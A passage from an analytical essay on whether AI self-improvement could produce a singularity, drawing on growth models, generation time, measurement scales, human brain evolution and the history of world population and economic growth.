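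A separate model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) leads to a similar conclusion. It compares how much a small gain in capability raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes further progress. Small gains grow over successive development cycles only while the ratio of the first effect to the second is above 1. In an illustrative scenario, the difficulty is 2/(1 − x), where x is the fraction of the way to the limit of current research methods. If the feedback has a constant strength of 3, the ratio starts at 1.5 and falls to 1 a third of the way to the limit. Self-amplification ends at that point, although most of the possible progress remains.

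Burtsev also shows that the speed of progress is a poor indicator of this ratio. Large budgets can produce rapid progress while the ratio is below 1, and a system whose ratio has just passed 1 may amplify its gains too slowly for anyone to notice.

### Generation time

A differential equation treats growth as continuous, so every gain immediately contributes to the next one. But AI development happens in rounds, in which researchers build a model, use it in their work and apply the results to its successor. Each round can take months. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time", and it determines whether a singularity is possible.

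If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, with time in years, A becomes infinite after exactly one year. If A instead changes only once a year, gaining A² all at once, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five years. This growth is superexponential, but A remains finite in every year. No growth law can produce a singularity as long as each step takes a year, because only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date.

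In the same example, the average doubling time falls from 12 months in the first year to about one month in the fifth, while the generation time stays at a year. Shrinking doubling times therefore don't show that the rounds are getting shorter.

A singularity requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. If successive rounds take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, a million of them take about 14 years, and the total increases without limit. If they take 1/2 year, 1/4 year, 1/8 year and so on, they all fit into one year. Solomonoff's intervals shrink at this same rate. Ord proves that the only other requirement is that A grows without bound from round to round, so adding 1 each time is enough.

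Meeting one requirement cannot make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, round n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A has 620 digits after just over two years, but it never becomes infinite. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. A reaches about 70 after 50 years and becomes infinite soon after year 100. A forecaster concerned with practical effects would worry far more about the first case, even though it has no singularity.

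Generation time can also stop shrinking with little warning. Suppose that the first round takes a year, each round is 10% shorter than the last, and each doubles A. If this continues, A becomes infinite after ten years. Now suppose that rounds shorten in the same way, but none can take less than a month. A grows identically in both cases for the first 9.2 years, reaching about 17 million. With the one-month minimum, it then reaches about 8.6 billion by the end of the tenth year and keeps growing 4,096-fold every year. An analyst with nine years of perfect data on A could not tell whether there was a minimum.

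Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum time that a round of improvement must take. Replacing the machines that print chips can take decades, and improving how models are trained takes months. An AI system might rewrite the software that directs its work in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from that alone to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. He describes a likely path on which growth is exponential at human speed, accelerates as machines take over research, becomes exponential again at machine speed and finally levels off. He bases the minimum on a judgement about engineering and doesn't estimate how short a round could become.

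Burtsev's model adds a limit on how fast gains can amplify when each development cycle takes a fixed time. However much research a laboratory does, a small extra gain can't grow at a rate above (ln R)/τ, where R is his ratio and τ is the cycle's length in years. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes a year, the gain grows by at most 50% a year. With six-month cycles, the limit is 125% a year.

### How the choice of measure changes the curve

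Progress in chess is linear in Elo points, exponential in the odds of winning, and takes a third shape when measured by the share of games won. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. Suppose a program gains 50 points a year on an opponent of constant strength, and there are no draws.

| Year | Elo points relative to the opponent | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
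|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 8 | −400 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 16 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 24 | +400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 32 | +800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The program's odds of winning improve by 33% a year, while its share of wins follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. In year 32 the program is still gaining 50 points a year, but someone who looked only at its share of wins might think that progress had nearly stopped.

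Changing the scale of measurement can change a growth law's exponent, and can even change whether growth is superexponential. If A follows a power law with exponent r, and c is positive, then A^c follows one with exponent 1 + (r − 1)/c. An exponent of 1.1 becomes 1.2 if the measure is the square root of A, and 1.05 if it is the square of A, but it stays above 1 in both cases. Taking logarithms has a larger effect, because it turns doubly exponential growth, which is superexponential, into ordinary exponential growth.

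None of these changes removes a singularity or alters its date. Ord calls two measures "similar" if unlimited growth in either implies unlimited growth in the other, and the blow-up condition gives the same result for both. But some reasonable measures of the same system aren't similar. One example is mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake.

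A system that fails at a constant average rate of once every 10 hours completes a one-hour task about 90% of the time. At one failure every 100 hours it succeeds 99% of the time, and at one every 1,000 hours, 99.9%. The time between failures could become infinite on a particular date, but that would only mean reliability had reached 100%. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where an early mathematical description contained a singularity that was only a product of the chosen coordinates. Similarly, an infinite time horizon (the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate) would only mean perfect reliability on tasks of the kind tested.

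Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Efficiency in this sense could accelerate while capability did not, for example if models were approaching a hard ceiling on what they could do. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited computing power might not help with tasks that have no clear way of scoring the answers. A forecaster who finds a singularity in one measure therefore has to show that the measure is connected to the abilities being forecast.

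### What could justify a family of curves?

A local measurement can be strong evidence if the forecaster has good reason to consider only a few curves. Suppose that only the exponential and the power law in the table are possible, the starting rate is known, and measurements have a typical error of 5%. A reading of 8.2 after three years then favours the exponential over the power law by about 27,000 to 1, which is excellent evidence against rapid acceleration. But the same reading favours the exponential over the logistic curve by only 1.08 to 1, so it is almost useless as evidence about a ceiling.

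Epidemiologists have tested how well such fitting works when the family of curves is correct. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) shows that perfect data would determine the parameters of six common growth models. In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) simulated an epidemic that followed a power law with an exponent of 0.98, then tried to recover the exponent from noisy case counts.

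With 50 time steps of data, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the exponent was typically only 2% to 7% above the lower end. When they added a ceiling to the model, they couldn't estimate the ceiling well until new cases had passed their peak. The precise exponent also depends on the family of curves they chose. Their model allows only exponents from 0 to 1, so they couldn't have detected a singularity with any amount of data.

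A well-understood mechanism can justify choosing a particular family of curves. Early in an epidemic, each case produces new cases at a roughly steady rate, which explains why growth is exponential. But the mechanism may hold only for the people infected so far. Sandberg and colleagues simulated epidemics in populations with two groups that differed in immunity and incubation period. Two epidemics with very different settings produced the same curve for 18 days and then diverged sharply. The research tasks that AI systems take over first may be similarly unrepresentative of the rest. Cunningham and colleagues note that human labour could become a bottleneck if AI systems can help with only some parts of research.

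Knowing one parameter independently can also help in estimating the others. In each of 500 trials, Sandberg and colleagues drew five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they didn't know the growth rate and 1.04 when they did. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because they assumed at the start that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The average of that range is exactly 1, so a forecaster who ignored the data and guessed that average would have done better on this test. They also warn that the uncertainty in any single trial is far larger than in the average.

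A ceiling known from other evidence is even more useful. A disease can't infect more people than there are in the population. In the simplest models, an epidemic stops growing once a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. If R₀ is 3, that is two thirds. But knowing only that a ceiling exists doesn't help much, as the oil forecasts show. Everyone agreed that the supply of oil was finite, but no one knew how much of it people would eventually extract. Machine intelligence presumably has physical limits too. Ord lists several lower limits that might apply first, including those of silicon chips, neural networks and training data, but nobody has reliably estimated any of these limits.

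For AI research, measuring the parts of the feedback loop separately is more promising. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively calculated that self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimated that each point has raised it by 9% since AI coding agents appeared. Within their model, this is evidence that no self-sustaining acceleration is under way. But they think the figure has been rising, and they stress that both the data and the model are highly uncertain.

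Generation time could narrow the range even if the growth law is unknown. If no round can be shorter than some fixed minimum, a singularity is impossible whatever f is. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report how long their main training rounds take. Reports of past rounds couldn't prove how short future ones might become, so evidence for a minimum would have to come from engineering constraints, such as the time it takes to run an essential experiment. Even a firm minimum would allow very fast growth, like the 4,096-fold annual increase in the example with monthly rounds.

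## What does human evolution show about returns to greater intelligence?

Human brain evolution is the only known case in which intelligence rose from the level of an ape to the level needed to design machines. Knowing how much ability each increase in brain size added would provide evidence about the growth exponent for intelligence itself, not only for chips or chess ratings. But fossils preserve little more than brain size, and the brain's internal design, the selection acting on it and the culture around it all changed as it grew.

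### The growth of the hominin brain

Hominins are humans and the extinct species more closely related to humans than to chimpanzees. The brain volumes below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) and the review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024).

| Hominins | Period | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest species | About 7 million years ago | About 350 ml |
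| *Australopithecus* | About 3 million years ago | About 450 ml, similar to great apes |
| *Homo naledi* | Overlapped with Neanderthals | 465–610 ml |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000–50,000 years ago | About 430 ml |
| Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* | Recent | About 1,350–1,500 ml |

The average brain volume of *Homo sapiens* peaked at 1,499 ml in the late Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, and has fallen since. *Homo floresiensis* made sophisticated tools with a brain less than a third of that size, so brain volume is an imperfect guide to ability even among hominins.

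Yudkowsky puts the human brain at around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The ratio of neurons is a little lower, at about three to one. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, and she estimates that the chimpanzee brain has about 28 billion.

Farming, writing and science all came after the human brain had reached its greatest size. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. The oldest reported stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, though some archaeologists dispute them, and handaxes appeared about 1.8 million years ago. Spoken language leaves no direct trace, so estimates of its age range from about 100,000 years to more than a million.

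### Gradual growth or bursts?

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, asked whether brains grew within each species or mainly when new species appeared. They collected 285 measurements of skull capacity and built 1,000 versions of the dataset, each with its own family tree, to allow for uncertain dates, body weights and relationships. After adjusting for body size, they found that brains grew over time within species, while the age difference between species had no significant effect. The number of times a lineage had split didn't predict brain size either. Brains grew faster within more recent species, so the overall pattern was gradual and accelerating.

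Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found bursts instead. He combined fourteen studies, grouped the fossils into intervals of 100,000 years and identified four phases:

| Millions of years ago | Brain size |
|---|---|
| 3.2 to 2.0 | Little change |
| 2.0 to 1.5 | Increase |
| 1.5 to 0.7 | Little change |
| 0.7 to 0.01 | Increase |

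On this reading, brains grew for only about 37% of the time. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* also finds repeated periods without growth and argues that processes within species would have produced smoother growth.

The studies disagree partly because they analyzed brain size differently. Gingerich tracked absolute brain volume along one broad lineage, while Püschel and colleagues separated the species and adjusted for body size. Their approach depends on assigning each fossil to the right species, which is often uncertain, although they repeated the analysis with different classifications.

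The evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for any one model of it. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019) fitted four models to brain size relative to body size and compared them by AICc, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. Accelerating growth with a trend towards larger brains scored −23.38, acceleration without a trend −21.93, and a trend without acceleration −17.56. Converted to evidence ratios in the usual way, these scores favour the first model over the third by about 18 to 1, but over the second by only about 2 to 1.

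Gingerich's data also show how quickly brains could have grown. He estimates that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, almost the same as biologists measure in living populations. In people today, one standard deviation is roughly a tenth of the average brain size. If brains had grown by that amount every generation, a fourfold increase would have taken about a hundred generations. Hominins took more than 200,000, so most of the changes must have cancelled out. The slow average pace reflects how seldom selection consistently favoured larger brains, and doesn't show that brains are hard to enlarge.

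### Yudkowsky's argument from selection

Yudkowsky uses the hominin record to argue that intelligence does not become steeply harder to improve on the way to the human level. If it did, going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, perhaps ten times as long. It took less time, which he illustrates with intervals of 1.8 million years for the later stage and 3.2 million for the earlier one.

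The comparison assumes that the later stage brought at least a comparable gain in ability, which nobody has measured. Yudkowsky relies on indirect evidence, such as brain sizes, preserved tools, campfires and the shape of the throat. He thinks that, taken together, this evidence looks like steady or slightly accelerating progress.

He also argues from the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19%, and more thinking brought little further benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain that saved the energy. Hominin brains grew instead, so over most of this period extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

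Yudkowsky accepts that selection for intelligence probably intensified as hominins came to depend on their brains. A constant gain per million years could then hide a falling gain per unit of selection. But he argues that the gain can't have fallen very far, because mutations with tiny benefits rarely spread. If a mutation raises its carriers' average number of offspring by a fraction s, in a population of N, it has a probability of about 2s of spreading to everyone, and takes about

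2 ln(N)/s

generations to do so. With a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, the probability is 6% and the spread takes 875 generations, or about 22,000 years. With an advantage a hundred times smaller, the probability is 0.06% and the spread takes about 2.2 million years. Had benefits fallen that far, evolution would have nearly stopped.

The formula limits how far the benefit in offspring can have fallen. To apply it to the growth of machine intelligence, Yudkowsky also needs several premises:

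- Humans are far more capable than apes, and most of the difference lies in individual brains.
- Selection for intelligence did not intensify enough to hide a steep rise in difficulty.
- The mutations that spread did so because they improved the kind of thinking that also helps with research.
- Engineers find improvements hard in roughly the same places as natural selection did, or find them easier.
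- Intelligence on Earth did not depend on extraordinary luck.

### What can a fourfold difference in size show?

The fourfold difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees isn't nearly enough to show how ability responds to size. Brain size grew alongside better neural design, language and culture, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The same problem arose with the research institute whose staff and computers always doubled together.

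Suppose, for illustration, that humans are 100 times as capable as chimpanzees on some scale, and that

ability = (brain size)^a × everything else

With brains four times as large, the value of a depends entirely on how much of the gain came from everything else.

| Gain from everything else | Gain from size | a | Effect of doubling the brain again |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 times | 3.3 | 10 times the ability |
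| 10 times | 10 times | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 50 times | 2 times | 0.5 | 1.4 times |

All three rows fit the comparison exactly. In the first two, ability rises faster than size, and in the last it rises more slowly. The figure of 100 is also arbitrary, because there is no agreed scale for measuring the abilities of different species.

Yudkowsky himself writes that the fourfold increase provides very little information about the returns on a larger brain with a fixed design, and he attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms for processing information. He argues that strong selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain were enough to make a human, evolution would have needed much less time. Gingerich's step rates support the claim that size could have changed quickly. But larger brains also use more energy,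 so they may have evolved slowly because hominins couldn't get enough food to make them worthwhile.

The evidence from humans rules out some extreme views. If every modest gain in intelligence required ten times as much hardware, the human brain would have to be enormous. Differences among people are also evidence against such views, since the mathematician John von Neumann was far more productive than an average scientist and his brain wasn't visibly much larger than average. Slightly larger brains don't produce huge gains either. Brain size and IQ have a correlation of about 0.3, and childhood nutrition or disease may explain part of it. Some people already have brains 25% larger than average, so that much extra size doesn't produce superintelligence by itself.

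Human brains eventually stopped growing, but this doesn't show that intelligence has a ceiling. Larger heads make childbirth more dangerous, which could have halted growth even if larger brains would have been far more intelligent. Yudkowsky doubts that this was a hard limit, because some people have unusually large heads and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. He concludes that recent selection for brain size itself has been weak. Either better thinking no longer led to more children, or extra neurons no longer improved thinking much, and we can't tell which from skull measurements.

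### Culture as a one-time gain

Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have landed on the Moon, but no one could have done it alone. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others attribute much of human success to culture that accumulates over generations. On this view, the important change was that people became good enough at learning from each other to keep what earlier generations had discovered.

A simple model shows why such a change can look like a jump in intelligence. Suppose each generation makes one unit of discoveries and also inherits a fixed share of what the previous generation knew. Knowledge levels off at 2 units if the share is 50%, at 10 units if it is 90%, and at 100 units if it is 99%. If nothing is lost, knowledge never levels off. Making each generation twice as inventive only doubles these totals. A small change in the brain that raised the share from 90% to 99% would have multiplied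 knowledge by ten without making anyone better at discovering things.

Once nothing is lost, this kind of improvement can go no further. This is why the cultural explanation threatens Yudkowsky's argument. In his 2013 report, he compares the problem to dividing the return on an investment portfolio, because the more of the human advantage comes from accumulated knowledge, the less can come from larger brains and better algorithms.

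Human brains didn't grow over the last 12,000 years while technology changed enormously, which supports the cultural explanation for at least that period. Genetic evolution may have contributed something. Yudkowsky cites molecular evidence that the rate of genetic change in humans has increased up to a hundredfold since farming began, but notes that much of this change may have affected digestion and skin colour.

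The explanation works less well for the gap between humans and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee that could receive another's skills directly would probably still never learn linear algebra. If knowledge and the ability to use it depend on each other, no one can separate their contributions.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Yudkowsky argued about what this means for AI in a conversation published in 2021. Ngo had at first been fairly persuaded that AI would improve suddenly because humans had. He changed his mind after looking at the details, because a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the human jump and would be absent when developers train AI systems. Yudkowsky replied that AI would have advantages of its own, since developers could run more and more of an AI system, whereas people can't join their brains together. Ngo objected that it was difficult to give a trained neural network more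 computing power while it was running. That was true of most systems in 2021, but developers have since built models that solve harder problems when given more computing power as they run.

Yudkowsky also argued that systems often contain thresholds. He thought it naive to treat culture as a unique threshold in human development and expect AI to develop smoothly. AI's path seems simple, he argued, only because nobody knows it yet. Ngo answered that people would do whatever AI systems couldn't, which would smooth out the effects. Early humans had no such help, and he suggested that they would have developed more gradually if they could have learned culture from another intelligent species.

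If the cultural explanation is right, making a designed mind larger should improve it without repeating the jump from ape to human, because such a mind can learn from human writing from the start. A faster mind would add to that knowledge sooner, to the extent that experiments could keep up. In his report, Yudkowsky considers one way a cultural jump could still happen again. Human communication may still be far from perfect sharing, and AI systems could copy complete skills from one to another. But he recognises that the first ability to accumulate knowledge may matter more than all later improvements to it.

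### Other explanations of brain growth

Herculano-Houzel describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Yudkowsky notes that the human brain's overall anatomy has hardly changed from the chimpanzee's, apart from a larger prefrontal cortex and probably many small adjustments. If size explains most of the difference in intelligence between the two species, enlarging an artificial mind without changing its design should keep improving it. This is the most encouraging account for developers who rely on larger models, but it doesn't establish whether each doubling in size would bring a larger or smaller gain than the last.

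The evidence from human evolution also can't be used to predict what a faster mind could do. Hominin brains became larger, but there is no sign that their neurons became much faster. The record of computer speeds has the same gap, because every researcher thought at human speed.

Some biologists think that brains grew through competition within the species, such as outwitting rivals or attracting mates. In such competition, a slightly better brain can bring a large reward because winning depends on being ahead of the others, so brains could keep growing even if each increase added little to general ability. Yudkowsky concedes that estimates of the returns to intelligence should be lower to the extent that this happened. A machine working out how proteins fold gains no special advantage from being slightly better than its rivals. On this account, a larger or faster mind might improve mainly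 at outwitting opponents, and its progress in research could be much slower than the growth of the hominin brain suggests.

González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, goes further and offers a model in which the brain expands without any direct selection for it. Each simulated female uses her skills to obtain energy, and her genes control how much of it goes into growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her fertility depends only on her number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Brain size at a given age, x, then evolves according to

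dx/dτ = ι Σ L_j S_j

Here τ is evolutionary time, and ι measures the supply of mutations. L_j measures how closely brain size varies with the number of follicles at age j, including effects that pass between individuals. S_j is the strength of selection for follicles at that age. If every L_j is zero, the brain doesn't evolve.

In González-Forero's simulation, brain size and the number of ovarian follicles late in life increase together, so selection for fertility enlarges the brain from about 0.6 kg to 1.3 kg. The simulation approximated the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species when he changed only three things: the mix of challenges that individuals faced, how quickly the returns to learning diminished, and how the skills of cooperating partners combined. Human-sized brains evolved when individuals often had to solve difficult problems alone to get food, and when further learning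 kept improving their skills. Accumulated culture could explain this continued improvement, because skilled people would always have more to learn. Earlier work with the same model found that competition between rivals did not produce stable human-sized brains, because such brains needed too much energy.

The model assumes no direct selection on the brain, because it makes fertility depend only on follicles and keeps survival constant. An earlier study that González-Forero cites concluded that direct selection on brain size must have driven the growth, but it assumed that selection for other traits didn't matter. Both approaches reproduce the increase from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens*, so fossil brain sizes alone can't show which kind of selection caused it.

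Even as a by-product, the brain is useful in this model because it supports the skills that bring in energy. For a designed mind, the prediction is that extra size will help as long as there is more worth learning. The model doesn't include extra speed, but a faster learner would presumably reach diminishing returns sooner.

### From natural selection to engineering

Even a correct account of hominin evolution would describe only how hard it was for natural selection to produce intelligence. Yudkowsky argues that engineers should find it easier. They can plan ahead and imagine a whole design, while natural selection has to reach a design through small steps that are each useful by themselves. For example, evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times, but engineers make them easily.

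But engineers could be faster than evolution at every stage and still have a differently shaped curve of intelligence over time. Suppose evolution took 500 million years to produce *Homo erectus* and 2 million more to produce *Homo sapiens*. Engineers might take 80 years to build a machine as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach the human level. The second stage would then take engineers slightly longer than the first, whereas evolution completed it in 1/250 of the time it spent on the first.

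Yudkowsky says he would be astonished if engineers could match chimpanzee intelligence but not human intelligence. Humans share most of their brain structures with chimpanzees, so he regards human intelligence as a thin layer of icing on a large cake. Engineers who could build the shared structures should be able to add the rest. A special obstacle at that point is possible, but nothing in the evidence suggests one.

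His argument is strongest for a machine that resembles a *Homo erectus* brain, but AI developers haven't built one. Their systems learned to write essays and solve mathematical problems, which humans began doing very late, while robots still lagged behind animals at moving through cluttered surroundings. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this in 2013, when he noted that chess programs beat people by methods that don't carry over to other tasks. If machines acquire abilities in a different order, the relative lengths of the evolutionary stages are a weak guide to how long the remaining stages of AI development will take.

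### The observer selection effect

The argument also depends on intelligence on Earth not being a freak event. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes two possibilities. In one, a smooth path leads from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life follow it. In the other, intelligence requires so much luck that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces it. Either way, every intelligent species finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet, because planets without intelligent life have no observers.

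An observer selection effect weakens any inference from the fact alone that humans evolved to the conclusion that intelligence is easy to produce. The origins of life, complex cells and nervous systems could also have been extremely improbable. Repeating evolution on a computer might then fail to produce intelligence, even with as much computation as evolution performed on Earth.

How much the effect matters depends on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose a fair coin decides whether 10 people or 1,000 people will exist. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were drawn at random from all observers of a certain kind. Someone who knows only that they exist should then consider the two outcomes equally likely. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that existing is evidence for more observers, which makes the larger group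 100 times as likely. When applied to evolution, the Self-Indication Assumption overwhelmingly favours a universe in which intelligence evolves fairly often. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation, and they look for evidence that still counts under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone.

Octopuses, crows and elephants have all evolved complex learning, memory and tool use on branches separate from the human one. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, but this selection effect doesn't guarantee that it evolved in others. These repeated successes are therefore evidence that a simple nervous system can develop a long way without extraordinary luck.

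Luck may have played a part both before and after that development. Shulman lists three possibilities in a set of slides: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the last step from the level of a crow or chimpanzee may be hard, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain. The lack of a second human-level species doesn't show which is right, because the first such species may prevent others from evolving. Humans are already the dominant tool users, and all other hominins are extinct. The same effect weakens Yudkowsky's argument that if returns to selection had fallen steeply, other species would have nearly caught up with humans. Neanderthals may have been competitors of this kind.

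The timing of evolutionary steps provides another test. A step is "hard" if it would usually take longer than the period in which a planet can support life. On the few planets where every hard step happens in time, the steps tend to be spread evenly over that period, however hard each one was. Shulman and Bostrom use Hanson's comparison with a burglar who has an hour to open several locks. If we hear only about burglars who succeeded, a lock that normally takes a million years to open seems to take no longer than one that normally takes ten hours.

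If there were n hard steps, the chance that a successful planet finishes them within the first fraction f of its habitable period is f^n. Humans appeared about four fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period. If there were seven hard steps, 21% of successful planets would have finished at least that early, but if there were fifty, only about one in 70,000 would have. The timing of human evolution is therefore evidence against a long series of hard steps.

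Shulman and Bostrom infer that probably at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. If there were seven hard steps and the last produced human intelligence, the chance that any of the other six fell within that period is less than 1%. Yudkowsky goes further and considers the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* too short for even one. That follows if the step could begin only once *Australopithecus* existed, since hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart. If the step could also have occurred in earlier mammals, it may have been possible for much longer, and it could have happened at any time, including recently.

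The selection effect therefore leaves much of the argument about hominins intact, including the evidence that the benefits of extra thinking outweighed its drawbacks and that hominin progress did not depend on a long run of luck. But the evolutionary history that observers are certain to find ends with a species able to ask the question, so the fossils would look the same even if further improvement became steeply harder just above the human level.

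## Did the world economy grow in stages or accelerate continuously?

The human brain stopped growing before farming began, but the human economy has grown ever since. In 10,000 BCE about four million people lived by hunting and gathering. In 2026 there are about 8.3 billion people, and the average person produces many times as much as a forager did. Growth has also become much faster. Some researchers see a single process that has accelerated since prehistory. Others see a few long periods of steady growth, with jumps in the growth rate between them.

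Most studies in this dispute use population estimates like those below. The figure for 25,000 BCE comes from the ecologist Edward Deevey, and the figures from 10,000 BCE to 1900 come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978).

| Period | World population | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000–10,000 BCE | 3.3 million to 4 million | 0.001% |
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 4 million to 170 million | 0.04% |
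| 1–1500 | 170 million to 425 million | 0.06% |
| 1500–1700 | 425 million to 610 million | 0.18% |
| 1700–1800 | 610 million to 900 million | 0.4% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 million to 1.6 billion | 0.6% |
| 1900–1960 | 1.6 billion to 3.0 billion | 1.0% |
| 1960–2026 | 3.0 billion to 8.3 billion | 1.5% |

The growth rate rises about thirtyfold with the start of farming and then changes little until 1500, as a theory of stages would predict. After 1500 it rises in every row, as a theory of continuous acceleration would predict. The last row does not show that growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen to about 1%.

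### Population and the hyperbola

In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, proposed that human population growth speeds up as the population gets larger. Most animals compete harder for food as their numbers rise, which slows their growth. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might protect itself better against hunger and other dangers. With N for the population, they wrote

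dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k)

and fitted this law to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They found k = 0.99, which corresponds to a growth exponent r of about 2.01. The fitted curve is

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The curve becomes infinite at 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026. At any moment before then, the next doubling takes about half of the remaining time.

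Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite. He used the date to draw attention to population growth. The formula nevertheless predicted well for more than thirty years. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, the population was still ahead of the formula's prediction in 1994. For the start of 2000, the formula gave 6.9 billion people, while the actual total was about 6.1 billion. For early October 2026, five weeks before the predicted date, it gives about 1.7 trillion, roughly 200 times the actual population.

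The economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola an economic explanation in 1993. Suppose that output is

Y = AP^α

where A is the level of technology, P is the population and α is less than 1 because the amount of land is fixed. In a Malthusian economy, any rise in income leads to more births or fewer deaths, until output per person returns to subsistence. Population is then proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If everyone has the same chance of a useful idea, and everyone can use the ideas of others, technology improves at a rate proportional to P. The population's growth rate is then proportional to P too, so r = 2.

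The result doesn't depend on these exact assumptions. If existing technology doesn't help people find new ideas, and α is two thirds, the growth rate is proportional to P^(2/3). The exponent r is then 5/3, which still leads to a singularity.

Kremer tested the theory on population estimates going back to 1 million BCE by comparing growth between successive dates with the population P at the earlier date. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that the data through 1960 gave a growth rate proportional to P^1.22, with a standard error of 0.11 on the exponent. Another of Kremer's estimates of the exponent was 1.03. These estimates correspond to r = 2.22 and r = 2.03.

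Kremer mainly wanted to explain past growth, but the law also implies a date when the population becomes infinite. With r = 2 and growth of 2% a year, as in the 1960s, that happens after 50 years, in the 2010s.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson, the economist from the 2008 debate, had proposed a different account in 2000, modelling two million years of world output as a combination of growth modes, long periods of roughly constant exponential growth. In the simplest version, output is a sum of exponentials, such as c₁e^(g₁t) + c₂e^(g₂t), each with its own starting size and growth rate. A mode that starts small but grows faster eventually makes up most of the total.

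| Growth mode | Doubling time of world output |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

In Hanson's fit, the industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of about 12% a year. The world economy as a whole has never grown that fast, and its output took from 2000 to 2019 to double. In the model, the transition from farming to industry is still incomplete.

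A sum of growth modes can look much like continuous acceleration, for example if farming produces 1,000 units and grows at 0.1% a year while industry produces 1 unit and grows at 3%.

| Year | Farming | Industry | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.10% |
| 100 | 1,105 | 20 | 0.15% |
| 200 | 1,221 | 403 | 0.82% |
| 300 | 1,350 | 8,103 | 2.6% |
| 400 | 1,492 | 162,755 | 3.0% |

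Total growth accelerates for three centuries even though neither sector's growth rate ever rises. An analyst who fitted a power law to the figures for years 200 and 300 would find r ≈ 1.65 and predict a singularity about 59 years later, but growth would level off at 3%.

Hanson's own forecast was almost as dramatic as a singularity. Output doubled about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next growth mode brings a similar speedup, world output will double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson wrote that "very large changes are actually to be expected within the next century." But the forecast extrapolates from only two transitions, which don't show what would cause a third.

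Roodman objects on theoretical grounds that the sum of growth modes doesn't explain how the state of the economy at one time produces a new mode later. Taken literally, the sum implies that the beginnings of industry already existed among our ancestors two million years ago and only recently became large enough to notice.

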